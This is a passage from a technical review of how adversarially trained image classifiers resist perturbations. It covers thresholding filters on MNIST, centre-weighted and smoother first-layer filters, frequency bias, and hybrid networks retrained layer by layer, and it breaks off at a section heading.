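Unlike many defences, this one works even when the attacker knows every weight, because no allowed perturbation can activate a unit whose margin exceeds the largest shift. The drawback is that the unit also outputs zero on the clean picture, so the next layer receives only the information that the unit's input was below the cut-off.

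By this definition, every filter followed by a ReLU is a thresholding filter to some extent, and a standard network already has many units that output zero. Thresholding could explain robustness only if adversarial training put many more units too far below the cut-off for a perturbation to activate them, while the units above it still carried enough information to classify the image.

### Three useful filters on MNIST

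Mądry and colleagues found a clear case of thresholding in 2017, when they inspected their small MNIST networks. Each network had 32 filters in the first convolution, 64 in the second, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Max-pooling followed each convolution and kept the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The group compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones that differed from each other only in their random starting weights. Adversarial training with ε = 0.3 gave 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy under 100 PGD steps with 20 restarts.

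The adversarially trained networks used only three of the 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight α and bias −β just rescales the picture and applies a cut-off:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

The output is zero for pixel values up to β/α, so a pixel is immune to the attack if its clean value is at most β/α − ε. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel, which has value 0, is immune if β/α is at least 0.3.

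White pixels are a different matter. With a cut-off of exactly 0.3 and α = 1, a white pixel gives 0.7 on the clean picture and 0.4 after the attacker darkens it by 0.3. But the three filters had different cut-offs, and two cut-offs are enough to protect both colours. Consider the combination

$$r(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7)}{0.4}$$

This is 0 for every value up to 0.3 and 1 for every value from 0.7 upwards, so a perturbation of 0.3 has no effect on pixels that start out fully black or fully white. The second convolution could do the subtraction, and max-pooling wouldn't interfere because both thresholded copies reach their maximum at the same pixel of each block. Mądry and colleagues do not report that their networks compute this function. They say only that the second layer is fairly sparse, has a wider range of weights than in the standard network, and is in effect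 connected to just the three useful channels.

Using a single weight probably also helps the network resist the attack. Individual MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, but the sum of 25 neighbouring pixels can take many values in between. A filter that adds up a 5 × 5 patch would have outputs near its cut-off at far more positions, and the attack could push those outputs across.

The network's accuracy held up to the perturbation budget of 0.3 used in training and dropped sharply soon after, as one would expect if the thresholds were only just high enough for the training attack.

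Mądry's group also tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. The group gives too little detail to tell why, but a filter that looks like a threshold is evidently not enough. The cut-offs have to be in the right places, and the later layers have to use what gets through without making the remaining perturbation harmful.

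### Digits and photographs

Other groups had more success with thresholds on digits. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that a standard network whose input pixels are first rounded to 0 or 1 was about as robust as the one from Mądry and colleagues. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the comparison depends on how the attacker gets around that. But the pixel counts make the result plausible. More than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% are between 0.2 and 0.8. With a cut-off at 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, the attacker can push only those 6% across, about 47 of the 784 pixels.

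*Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) found similar counts, with about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1. It also found that attacks often changed background pixels, and that removing those changes restored the correct label. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), adding an explicit thresholding layer let MNIST networks reach good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. The layer removed the need to learn the thresholds, but it didn't expand what the network could compute, since the original network could have learned the same thresholds.

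On MNIST, the filtering account is almost literally true. A fixed operation on the pixels can remove most of the perturbation, and the later layers can work much as they would in a standard network.

A cut-off that lowers the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) for digits can raise it for photographs, which have no such gap between dark and light. For an idealised digit with 10% white pixels and 90% black ones, where the attacker moves every pixel by 0.3, a ReLU with a cut-off at 0.3 lowers the PSR from 0.95 to 0.43. For a photograph whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a perturbation of 8/255, the same cut-off raises the PSR from 0.054 to 0.078.

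The ratio rises because the cut-off subtracts 0.3 from every value that passes it but leaves the perturbation of that value at full size. On the digit, this loss is small compared with the gain from setting 90% of the pixels to zero. On the photograph, the cut-off sets only the darkest 30% to zero, which removes their detail along with the perturbation.

Rounding each colour value in the photograph to 0 or 1 would leave only about 6% of the values within reach of the cut-off, roughly the same share as for the digit, but it would remove most of the shading. Finer rounding would keep more of the shading but let more of the perturbation through. With eight levels there would be seven cut-offs, and about 44% of the values would be within reach of one. A value that crossed a cut-off would also jump by a whole level, or 0.14, which is more than four times the perturbation budget.

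### What thresholds leave open

A threshold protects against many small changes but not against a few large ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained MNIST networks against attacks measured in different norms. In the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, many of the 32 first-layer filters had just one non-zero weight. The networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks had no such filters.

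The ℓ∞-trained network kept 90.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.3, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 10. This difference makes sense because no threshold between black and white can filter out a change from one to the other. The ℓ2 budget is enough to turn four black pixels completely white, and the ℓ1 budget is enough to turn ten.

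PGD alone would have missed most of this weakness. In the ℓ2 norm it left the network with 68.8% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label instead of gradients, reduced accuracy to 18.2%. A unit below its cut-off has a gradient of zero, which correctly reflects that a tiny change has no effect but does not show that a large one would. This is gradient masking, and Maini and colleagues note that earlier researchers had suspected thresholding filters of causing it. The masking also casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' finding that their MNIST network resisted quite large ℓ2 perturbations, since they tested this with PGD.

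Under the ℓ∞ budget used in training, the same zero gradient can be accurate. If a black pixel can't reach the cut-off, no allowed change to it has any effect through that filter. Only units that an allowed change could push across their cut-off, like the one at −0.02 in the earlier example, could mislead a gradient attack. Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters in a network and its robustness or gradient masking.

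Thresholding can make a model robust but also make it ignore changes that matter, even within the ℓ∞ budget. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy model that thresholds MNIST pixels and so resists ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 0.5. Some changes within that budget would lead a person to label the digit differently but leave the thresholded image exactly the same, so the model confidently gives the old label.

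### First-layer filters in 71 robust models

*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the largest study of filters in adversarially trained networks. It covers 71 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboards of RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The models have 13 architectures and contain 615,863,744 filters of size 3 × 3. For comparison, Gavrikov and Keuper trained a standard model of each architecture, but they used pretrained models for ImageNet because their own training gave poor results there.

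A filter in their count is a single 3 × 3 grid of weights connecting one input channel to one output channel. The first convolution of a WideResNet-34-10 has three input channels and 16 output channels, so it contains 48 filters. Each of the widest layers near the end has 640 × 640, or 409,600.

To compare so many grids, Gavrikov and Keuper discarded those whose largest weight was at most 1% of the largest in the layer. They divided each remaining grid by its own largest absolute weight, so that only its pattern mattered. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds nine basic patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between grids they explain. Every 3 × 3 grid is the average grid plus a weighted sum of these nine patterns, so nine coefficients describe it completely.

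The basic patterns were nearly the same for both kinds of model, but the filters of the adversarially trained models were more varied. The first pattern accounted for 67% of the variation in the standard models and 39% in the adversarially trained ones, where the rest was spread more evenly over the other patterns.

For each pattern i, Gavrikov and Keuper compared the distribution of coefficients in the adversarially trained models, Pᵢ, with that in the standard models, Qᵢ, using a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

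$$D = \sum_i v_i \sum_x \left[P_i(x)\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)} + Q_i(x)\log\frac{Q_i(x)}{P_i(x)}\right]$$

Here vᵢ is the share of the variation that pattern i accounts for. The divergence is 0 if the distributions match and has no upper limit. For example, suppose there is one pattern whose coefficients fall into two bins, split 50/50 in one group of models. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.01 if the split in the other group is 55/45, 0.17 if it is 70/30 and 0.56 if it is 84/16.

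The differences between datasets were large:

| Dataset | Divergence | 3 × 3 filters per model (average) | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 9.1 million | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 9.3 million | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 2.0 million | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 4/255 |

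Gavrikov and Keuper think the small divergence between robust and standard filters on ImageNet is probably better explained by the models' limited robustness, their far fewer 3 × 3 filters and the smaller perturbation budget they faced than by any real similarity between the filters. The divergence could also be read as a sign that adversarial training changes filters less on harder datasets. Gavrikov and Keuper also suspect that the CIFAR networks are larger than their task requires. If so, standard training would leave many of their filters nearly unused, while adversarial training would make use of them.

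The first convolution has too few filters to affect these overall figures much. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore divided each network into ten parts by depth and treated the first convolution separately. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the divergence was low through most of the network, with a peak in the last fifth and a second, isolated peak in the first convolution. The isolated peak vanished when they added filters from the next layers, so the change near the input is confined to the first layer. The peak in the last fifth suggests that adversarial training changes the deep layers as well.

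The divergence estimated for the first convolution may be too high, because the standard models have at most a few thousand first-layer grids in total, and small samples tend to inflate the estimate. Many of the leaderboard models were also trained on extra data that the standard models did not have, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of the difference.

The filters themselves are more convincing. In a standard WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10, the first layer has the usual variety of patterns. In the adversarially trained version, many filters have nearly all their weight on the centre pixel, and Gavrikov and Keuper report the same for almost all the robust models. Such a filter ignores the neighbouring pixels and computes a weighted sum of the three colour values at one point:

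$$z = w_R R + w_G G + w_B B + b$$

This is the colour equivalent of the one-weight filters on MNIST. With weights of 0.5 each and a bias of −0.85, a mid-grey pixel (0.5 in every channel) gives −0.10, and a brighter pixel whose three values sum to 2.3 gives +0.30. These outputs match the first example, so the filter blocks any perturbation of the grey pixel and passes on any change in the brighter one.

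### Whether these filters remove perturbations

According to the study's abstract, the first layer forms filters that can "partially eliminate perturbations", whatever the architecture. In the body of the paper, Gavrikov and Keuper offer this as a hypothesis, suggesting that the weighted sums and the ReLU might together act as thresholds that remove small perturbations. They support it with activation maps from a single adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10. They passed a picture of a cat and a perturbed copy through a random selection of the network's centre-weighted filters and plotted the differences. Each map has blank regions where the perturbation left no trace. In some maps the blank region is the cat, and in others it is the background or foreground.

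Thresholding would produce maps like these, but the maps don't show how much of the perturbation is removed, and Gavrikov and Keuper don't report it. They also don't include matching maps from a standard network, which would have blank regions too, wherever the network's units stay below zero.

Thresholding is also limited because different filters blank out different regions, and the next layer receives all the channels. If one channel is zero over the cat and another is not, the perturbation of the cat still gets through in the second. To remove it completely, every channel would have to be zero there, which would leave the network with no information about the cat. Thresholding can reduce the number of channels that carry a perturbation at a given point, which may well make attacks harder, but on a photograph it can't clear the perturbation from any region whose detail still reaches the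 next layer.

The shape of the filters does not prove thresholding either. A centre-weighted filter with a high enough bias never outputs zero and passes a mix of the colours to the next layer. The principal component analysis covered only the weights, but in a WideResNet the cut-off also depends on the stored mean and learned shift of the batch normalisation before the first ReLU.

Similar filters can arise without adversarial training. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 pictures with 90% of their pixels dropped at random. The network's first-layer filters also had their large weights at the centre. Missing neighbours make comparisons between adjacent pixels unreliable, which would be enough to explain why the filters don't rely on them, even though there were no small perturbations for a threshold to remove.

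Adversarial perturbations also make such comparisons unreliable, which suggests a rival explanation that needs no threshold. One filter might subtract a pixel value from its neighbour, with weights of 0.75 and −0.75, while another adds the three colour values of a pixel, each with a weight of 0.5. The absolute weights sum to 1.5 in both, so an attacker can shift either output by at most 0.047. In a smooth part of a photograph, neighbouring values might differ by 0.04, which gives the first filter a signal of only 0.03, and the attacker can more than cancel that. The second filter has a signal of 0.75 on a mid-grey pixel, about 16 times the largest possible shift.

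A network could therefore lower the PSR after its first layer by replacing differences with sums, even if no unit fell below its cut-off. This fits the explanations based on lower amplification or different features at least as well as it fits the one based on filtering. A classifier still has to find edges, so if the first convolution doesn't compare neighbouring pixels, a deeper layer must do so with the perturbation still present.

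The thresholding explanation could be tested directly with little computation. For each first-layer unit, one could measure on clean images how far the pre-activation lies below the cut-off, and count the positions where this distance exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No allowed perturbation can activate the unit at those positions, so the test doesn't require an attack. If thresholding explains the centre-weighted filters, the count should be much higher in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. It should also fall if the perturbation budget grows beyond the one used in training, as the accuracy of the MNIST network did.

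A more recent example shows a first-layer filter that matters under perturbation without acting as a threshold. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for small sets of filters that reproduce a whole network's output when all its other filters are set to zero. In a small CIFAR-10 ResNet with 72 filters, they compared two such sets for a picture of a bird. They had checked one set only on sample pictures, but had used a verification program to prove that the other set's score for the correct class stayed close to the full network's under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.015, or just under 4/255.

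The two sets shared three first-layer filters, and the proven set had one more. In Hadad and colleagues' example, much of the perturbation lay below the bird. There, the three shared filters gave negative or near-zero outputs, while the additional one responded strongly. This first layer has no ReLU, so its negative outputs are not cut off, and the additional filter doesn't block anything. Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may help to stabilise the signal in the perturbed region, but offer the example only as an illustration. The proof also concerns agreement between the small set and the full network, so even a network that an attack fools could have a set of filters that provably agrees with it.

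The thresholding hypothesis is still largely untested on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded the first convolutions of the ImageNet models from their study because these use filters larger than 3 × 3, though they expected the same result there. Larger filters can also average over many neighbouring pixels, and *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes the first-layer filters of adversarially trained ImageNet networks as much smoother than those of standard ones.

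## Smoother filters and the removal of fine-grained noise

A filter that averages neighbouring pixels can weaken a perturbation without a cut-off, because positive and negative changes cancel in the sum. The amount of cancellation depends on how quickly the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel.

### What averaging removes

Take a single row of pixels and a filter with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Suppose the attacker adds +ε and −ε to alternate pixels. At a pixel that received +ε, the output changes by

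$$\tfrac14(-\epsilon)+\tfrac12(+\epsilon)+\tfrac14(-\epsilon)=0$$

and the changes cancel in the same way at every other pixel. If the attacker adds +ε to every pixel instead, the output changes by ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ε, so the whole perturbation gets through.

The two patterns differ in spatial frequency, the number of cycles a pattern completes per pixel. The alternating pattern completes half a cycle per pixel, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent, and the constant one has a frequency of zero. Any perturbation is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and this filter multiplies each wave by a factor that depends only on its frequency. That factor is the filter's frequency response. At a frequency of f cycles per pixel, it is

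$$H(f) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi f)$$

The filter keeps 85% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every eight pixels and half the amplitude of one that repeats every four pixels, and it completely removes a wave that repeats every two pixels. Applying it along the rows and then along the columns is equivalent to applying a 3 × 3 filter, which removes one-pixel checkerboards and one-pixel stripes.

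Random noise contains all frequencies equally on average, so the 3 × 3 filter reduces its standard deviation to 3/8 of the original. An attacker who knows the weights can do better by choosing a constant shift, which the filter does not reduce.

Smoothing a filter does not reduce the maximum change an ℓ∞ attacker can make to a single output, which depends only on the sum of the filter's absolute weights. The filter (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4), which measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours, has the same sum as the smooth filter but responds in the opposite way, passing an alternating pattern in full and cancelling a constant one. But photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so the smooth filter passes far more of the signal and has a much lower perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR).

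### Total variation in three ImageNet networks

Total variation (TV) measures the roughness of a filter by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights. In one common form, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(w)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|w_{i+1,j}-w_{i,j}|+|w_{i,j+1}-w_{i,j}|\big)$$

where w with subscripts i and j is the weight in row i and column j. In one dimension, the smooth filter above has a TV of 0.5 and the difference filter has a TV of 1.5.

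In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen measured the total variation (TV) of filters in standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The standard versions were public pretrained models, and the group trained the others against seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 3. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about 2/255.

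| Network | Mean filter TV, standard | Mean filter TV, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy, standard → adversarially trained | Robust accuracy, standard → adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | 56.5% → 39.8% | 0.2% → 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | 69.8% → 43.6% | 0.1% → 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | 76.1% → 57.9% | 0.4% → 36.1% |

Adversarial training lowered the filters' mean TV by 42% in AlexNet and 38% in GoogLeNet, but raised it by 9% in ResNet-50, even though the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the most robust of the three. Chen and colleagues' summary that filters in the adversarially trained networks are, on average, much smoother is therefore true of AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not ResNet-50. ResNet-50's first convolution did become smoother, so the rise must come from later layers. Together, the three networks support the narrower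 claim that adversarial training on ImageNet smooths the first convolution.

The smoothing is also visible in pictures of the filters. Chen's group paired each of the 64 first-layer filters in their normally trained version of AlexNet with the most similar filter in the adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained filter was usually smoother. The adversarially trained filters were also less varied, and many of their edge detectors were black and white where the standard ones were coloured.

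TV is a crude measure for comparing whole networks, because it grows with the size of the weights as well as with their roughness. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, as in ResNet-50, doubling every weight doubles the TV but has almost no effect on the network's output once the normalisation adjusts. Dividing each filter's TV by the sum of its absolute weights would correct for this and show whether the small rise in ResNet-50 reflects rougher filters or only larger weights.

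On CIFAR-10, the first-layer filters seem to change differently. Gavrikov and Keuper found centre-weighted filters there, which are not smooth. If the centre weight w is the only non-zero weight, the filter's TV is 4|w| and it multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so it cannot selectively remove fine-grained noise. Smoothing in the first layer may therefore be typical of networks with large first-layer filters, such as the 11 × 11 filters of AlexNet, rather than of adversarial training in general.

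### A test with Gaussian noise

To test whether the smooth filters block noise, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to ImageNet pictures. They compared the total variation (TV) of each channel's activation map with and without the noise in standard and adversarially trained AlexNets. After the first convolution, the noise made most of the standard network's maps rougher, while the TV of the adversarially trained network's maps stayed nearly the same. The adversarially trained network's maps also changed less in later layers, but the difference between the networks shrank with depth. Chen and colleagues concluded that most of the noise removal happens in the lower layers.

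The noise in this test was random, not adversarial. Its ℓ2 norm was about 31, ten times the budget used in training, but it had no preferred direction, and averaging removes much of such noise.

TV would be a poor way to detect an attack that avoids the frequencies the smooth filters block. Adding a constant to an activation map shifts every activation but leaves the TV unchanged, and a slowly varying perturbation would barely change it. So the result is good evidence that the first layer of the adversarially trained AlexNet suppresses pixel-wise noise, but almost no evidence about whether it suppresses perturbations computed against that network. Measuring the PSR under PGD would have tested that directly.

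Smoother filters do not guarantee better accuracy on noisy pictures. Among pictures that both versions of AlexNet classified correctly without noise, the standard version had 10.8% accuracy under Gaussian noise and the adversarially trained version had 56.0%. But adversarial training lowered accuracy under the same kind of noise from 56.4% to 26.6% for GoogLeNet, whose filters had also become smoother, and from 45.7% to 33.6% for ResNet-50. AlexNet, the only one of the three networks that became more accurate, is also the one in which Chen's group tracked the noise.

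### Smoothing filters directly

Smoothness could accompany robustness without causing it. To test whether it was a cause, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, smoothed the first-layer filters of networks they had already trained. They added to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours, multiplied by a constant ρ, and did not retrain the networks.

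Smoothing with ρ = 1 raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet under PGD at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet without smoothing scored 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images. Adding smoothing to that network lowered its accuracy under the attack to 33.7%, but raised it when the perturbation budget was three times as large.

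On these figures, smoothing reproduces only a small part of what adversarial training achieves, and even the 8.6% may be an overestimate. When Wang and colleagues tripled the perturbation budget, the smoothed standard network still scored 7.8%. An undefended network's accuracy should fall close to zero at that budget, so PGD may have missed perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

In another respect, the test is unfair to smoothing because the formula changes the size of the weights as well as their smoothness, and the later layers had learned to work with the original outputs. With ρ = 1, for example, a filter with nine equal weights becomes nine times as large. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that such filters don't always make a network robust.

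In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) avoided the problem of mismatched layers. A normal convolution combines neighbouring positions and different channels in one step. They split it into spatial filters, which each work on a single channel, and 1 × 1 filters, which combine the channels at one position. They left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the 1 × 1 filters.

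The resulting networks were nearly as accurate on clean pictures as fully trained ones. On CIFAR-10 they were also more robust, though only compared with other networks that had no adversarial training. Smoothing the random filters improved robustness further, with a relative gain in accuracy of more than 25% under the strongest attack tested and no loss on clean pictures.

That result suggests that smoothness can contribute to robustness. But Cazenavette and colleagues also examined the trained spatial filters of a ConvMixer, a recent convolutional design with larger 8 × 8 filters. These filters already concentrated on low frequencies, yet learned filters were more vulnerable than random ones. The group infers that learned filters must be vulnerable for some other reason, and suggests that the network may be exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data. This is close to the account based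 on different features, since a smooth filter can still pass non-robust features.

Their attacks were weak. The budget was 1/255 in the ResNet comparison, an eighth of the usual size, and PGD took only two steps because longer attacks left too little accuracy to compare. The gap between random and learned filters also vanished when the group trained both kinds of network on adversarial examples. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of what smoothness can do in a standard network, but does not show how much it contributes in an adversarially trained one.

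### The bias towards low frequencies and its cost

A network can favour low frequencies even if its first-layer filters don't look smooth, because later layers can also ignore fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured this preference in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images. They gave every wave the same norm and recorded the error rate at each frequency.

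A standard WideResNet-28-10 made many errors on perturbed images unless the perturbation was at the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the network's errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. This increase was clearer when Yin and colleagues added random noise only at the very lowest frequencies, where the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same trade-off for another WideResNet.

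The drawback appears with ordinary image distortions. Blur and random noise mostly affect fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast change broad areas of the picture. The table combines results from Yin and colleagues for CIFAR-10 and from Chen and colleagues for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures cover only pictures that both versions of the network classified correctly before distortion.

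| Distortion | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 24.9% | 50.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 41.4% | 43.6% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 61.5% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 64.5% | 3.7% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training left the network almost unable to cope with fog and low contrast, and it either helped slightly or hurt under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the losses were milder and the gains larger, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 87.3%.

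Frequency only partly explains these distortions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting it to handle fog better. The network became more resistant to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, since most of the information in photographs is in the low frequencies.

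Some of the fine detail that adversarially trained networks neglect is usable. In *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) inserted a module after the first convolution that separates the fine detail in the activation maps, processes it with three extra convolutional layers and adds it back. They also added a penalty to the training loss to stop the network from neglecting this detail. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.7% to 53.8% for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and from 54.7% to 57.6% for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both.

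The extra layers may account for some of that gain. Zhang and colleagues made a more telling comparison by adversarially training a ResNet-18 that passed on only the unprocessed high-frequency part of its activations. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.3%, against 47.1% for the normal network, and its clean accuracy was 76.5%, against 80.2%. If robustness depended on removing fine detail near the input, this network should have done much worse. The separation between frequencies was gradual, so some low-frequency information would have got through as well, but the result makes it hard to treat high frequencies simply as the part of the image that carries the attack.

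### Where the remaining perturbations lie

PGD can use any frequency, and it adapts to the network it attacks. Yin and colleagues computed perturbations against their standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the spectra of those that caused errors. The perturbations against the standard network were spread almost evenly over all frequencies, so they had far more fine detail than a photograph. Those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, with a spectrum much like that of a photograph.

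A white-box test of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network therefore consists largely of coarse perturbations, which a smoothing filter would let through. A smooth first layer could explain why the network resists fine-grained perturbations, but not why it also resists many coarse ones. The network must have some other protection against those, such as lower gain at low frequencies or a reliance on features that small, coarse changes cannot alter.

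The same objection applies to *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), which attributes robustness to greater reliance on low-frequency information. The researchers also found that clean and adversarial pictures differ mainly at low frequencies. Relying on the part of the picture that the attack changes most can't by itself make a network robust.

Attackers can also deliberately target low frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes 2019 research showing that low-frequency perturbations defeated the best defences of the time nearly as easily as they defeated undefended networks.

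How far adversarial training shifts the perturbations in frequency depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) modified PGD to work within a chosen range of frequencies. At each step, they split the gradient into frequency components, zeroed those outside the range, and converted the rest back into pixels. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack then takes the sign of each value, which puts some energy back into other frequencies. They ran the attack on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

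On CIFAR-10, Maiya and colleagues found that high-frequency attacks worked best on the standard network and low-frequency attacks worked best on the adversarially trained one, as Yin's results would suggest. On the two ImageNet datasets, attacks on the standard networks already relied on low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without changing which frequencies the networks were most vulnerable to. This difference between datasets persisted when they used VGG-16 networks and when they shrank the ImageNet pictures, so neither the architecture nor the picture size seems to be the cause.

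The group then trained networks on perturbations that mixed low and high frequencies in varying proportions. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving more weight to low frequencies generally made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, although on ImageNet robustness dropped sharply once that weight reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose and then fell steeply as the weight increased, because the network also needed training on high-frequency perturbations.

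Later work mostly agrees that the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable depend on both the data and the network. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that standard networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, and those for TinyImageNet mainly to low ones. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the low and middle frequencies of adversarial examples caused the errors in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, while the middle and high frequencies caused them in standard networks. The adversarial examples still contained more high-frequency energy than natural pictures, so the shift toward lower frequencies was perhaps less complete than Yin's spectra suggested. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust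 Classifier Training* (2026), a standard ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 model, though the ImageNet model was a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network.

The clearest smoothing appears on ImageNet, where attacks depend least on high frequencies. Smoothing would be most useful on CIFAR-10, where perturbations against standard networks contain the most fine detail, but there the typical first-layer filter after adversarial training has its weight on one pixel and smooths nothing. When Maiya and colleagues removed most of the highest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy hardly changed on the ImageNet datasets. A network can therefore smooth its filters there with little loss of accuracy, whether or not smoothing protects it.

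Filter size may partly resolve this. A 3 × 3 filter can barely weaken a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, but an 11 × 11 filter can average over more than a full cycle and remove most of the pattern. AlexNet's smooth filters may therefore weaken the middle frequencies that attacks on ImageNet use, as well as the finest noise. One could test this by computing PGD perturbations against each network, splitting them into frequency bands, and measuring how much of each band remains after the first convolution, relative to the signal.

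## Retraining early or late layers to see which ones matter

Adversarial training changes the filters of the first convolution, but the network may not need the new filters to resist attacks. To test this, researchers attack hybrid networks, which have some layers from adversarial training and the rest from standard training.

### How partial adversarial training works

Swapping layers between two finished networks would prove little. Each network has its own arbitrary order of channels, so the later layers of one can't make sense of what the early layers of another send them. Partial adversarial training avoids this by starting from a single network. A researcher trains all of it, either adversarially or on clean images, and picks a cut between two layers. The layers before the cut are the front, and those after it are the back. The researcher then freezes one part, resets the other to random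 weights, and retrains it the other way. This gives four possible hybrids:

| Frozen part | Retrained part | Resulting network | Part fitted to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust front | Back, on clean images | Robust front, standard back | Back |
| Standard front | Back, adversarially | Standard front, robust back | Back |
| Robust back | Front, on clean images | Standard front, robust back | Front |
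| Standard back | Front, adversarially | Robust front, standard back | Front |

A network with robust early layers and standard late layers can be made by retraining the late layers of a robust network on clean data, or by adversarially retraining the early layers of a standard network. The reverse combination can also be made in two ways. The two methods don't give equivalent networks, because the retrained layers adapt to the frozen ones. In adversarial retraining, PGD attacks the whole network, including the frozen layers, so the retrained layers can learn to compensate for weaknesses in the frozen ones, whereas clean retraining gives them no reason to.

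Because resetting and retraining layers has effects of its own, Bakiskan and colleagues made a matched control for each hybrid by retraining the same layers the way they were originally trained. They moved the boundary between frozen and retrained layers through a ResNet and a VGG one layer at a time. They let batch normalisation's stored means and variances keep updating even in the frozen layers, because clean and perturbed images produce different values and outdated ones would have hampered training.

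In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel ran all four kinds of hybrid on VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and ImageNet for ResNet-50 only, and attacked the networks with 200 steps of PGD. They mostly moved the cut by whole modules, which in a ResNet are the first convolution, the four stages and the final layer. They concluded that retraining only the early layers is "necessary and sufficient" for robustness, but necessity and sufficiency have to be tested with different hybrids.

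### Robust early layers with a standard back

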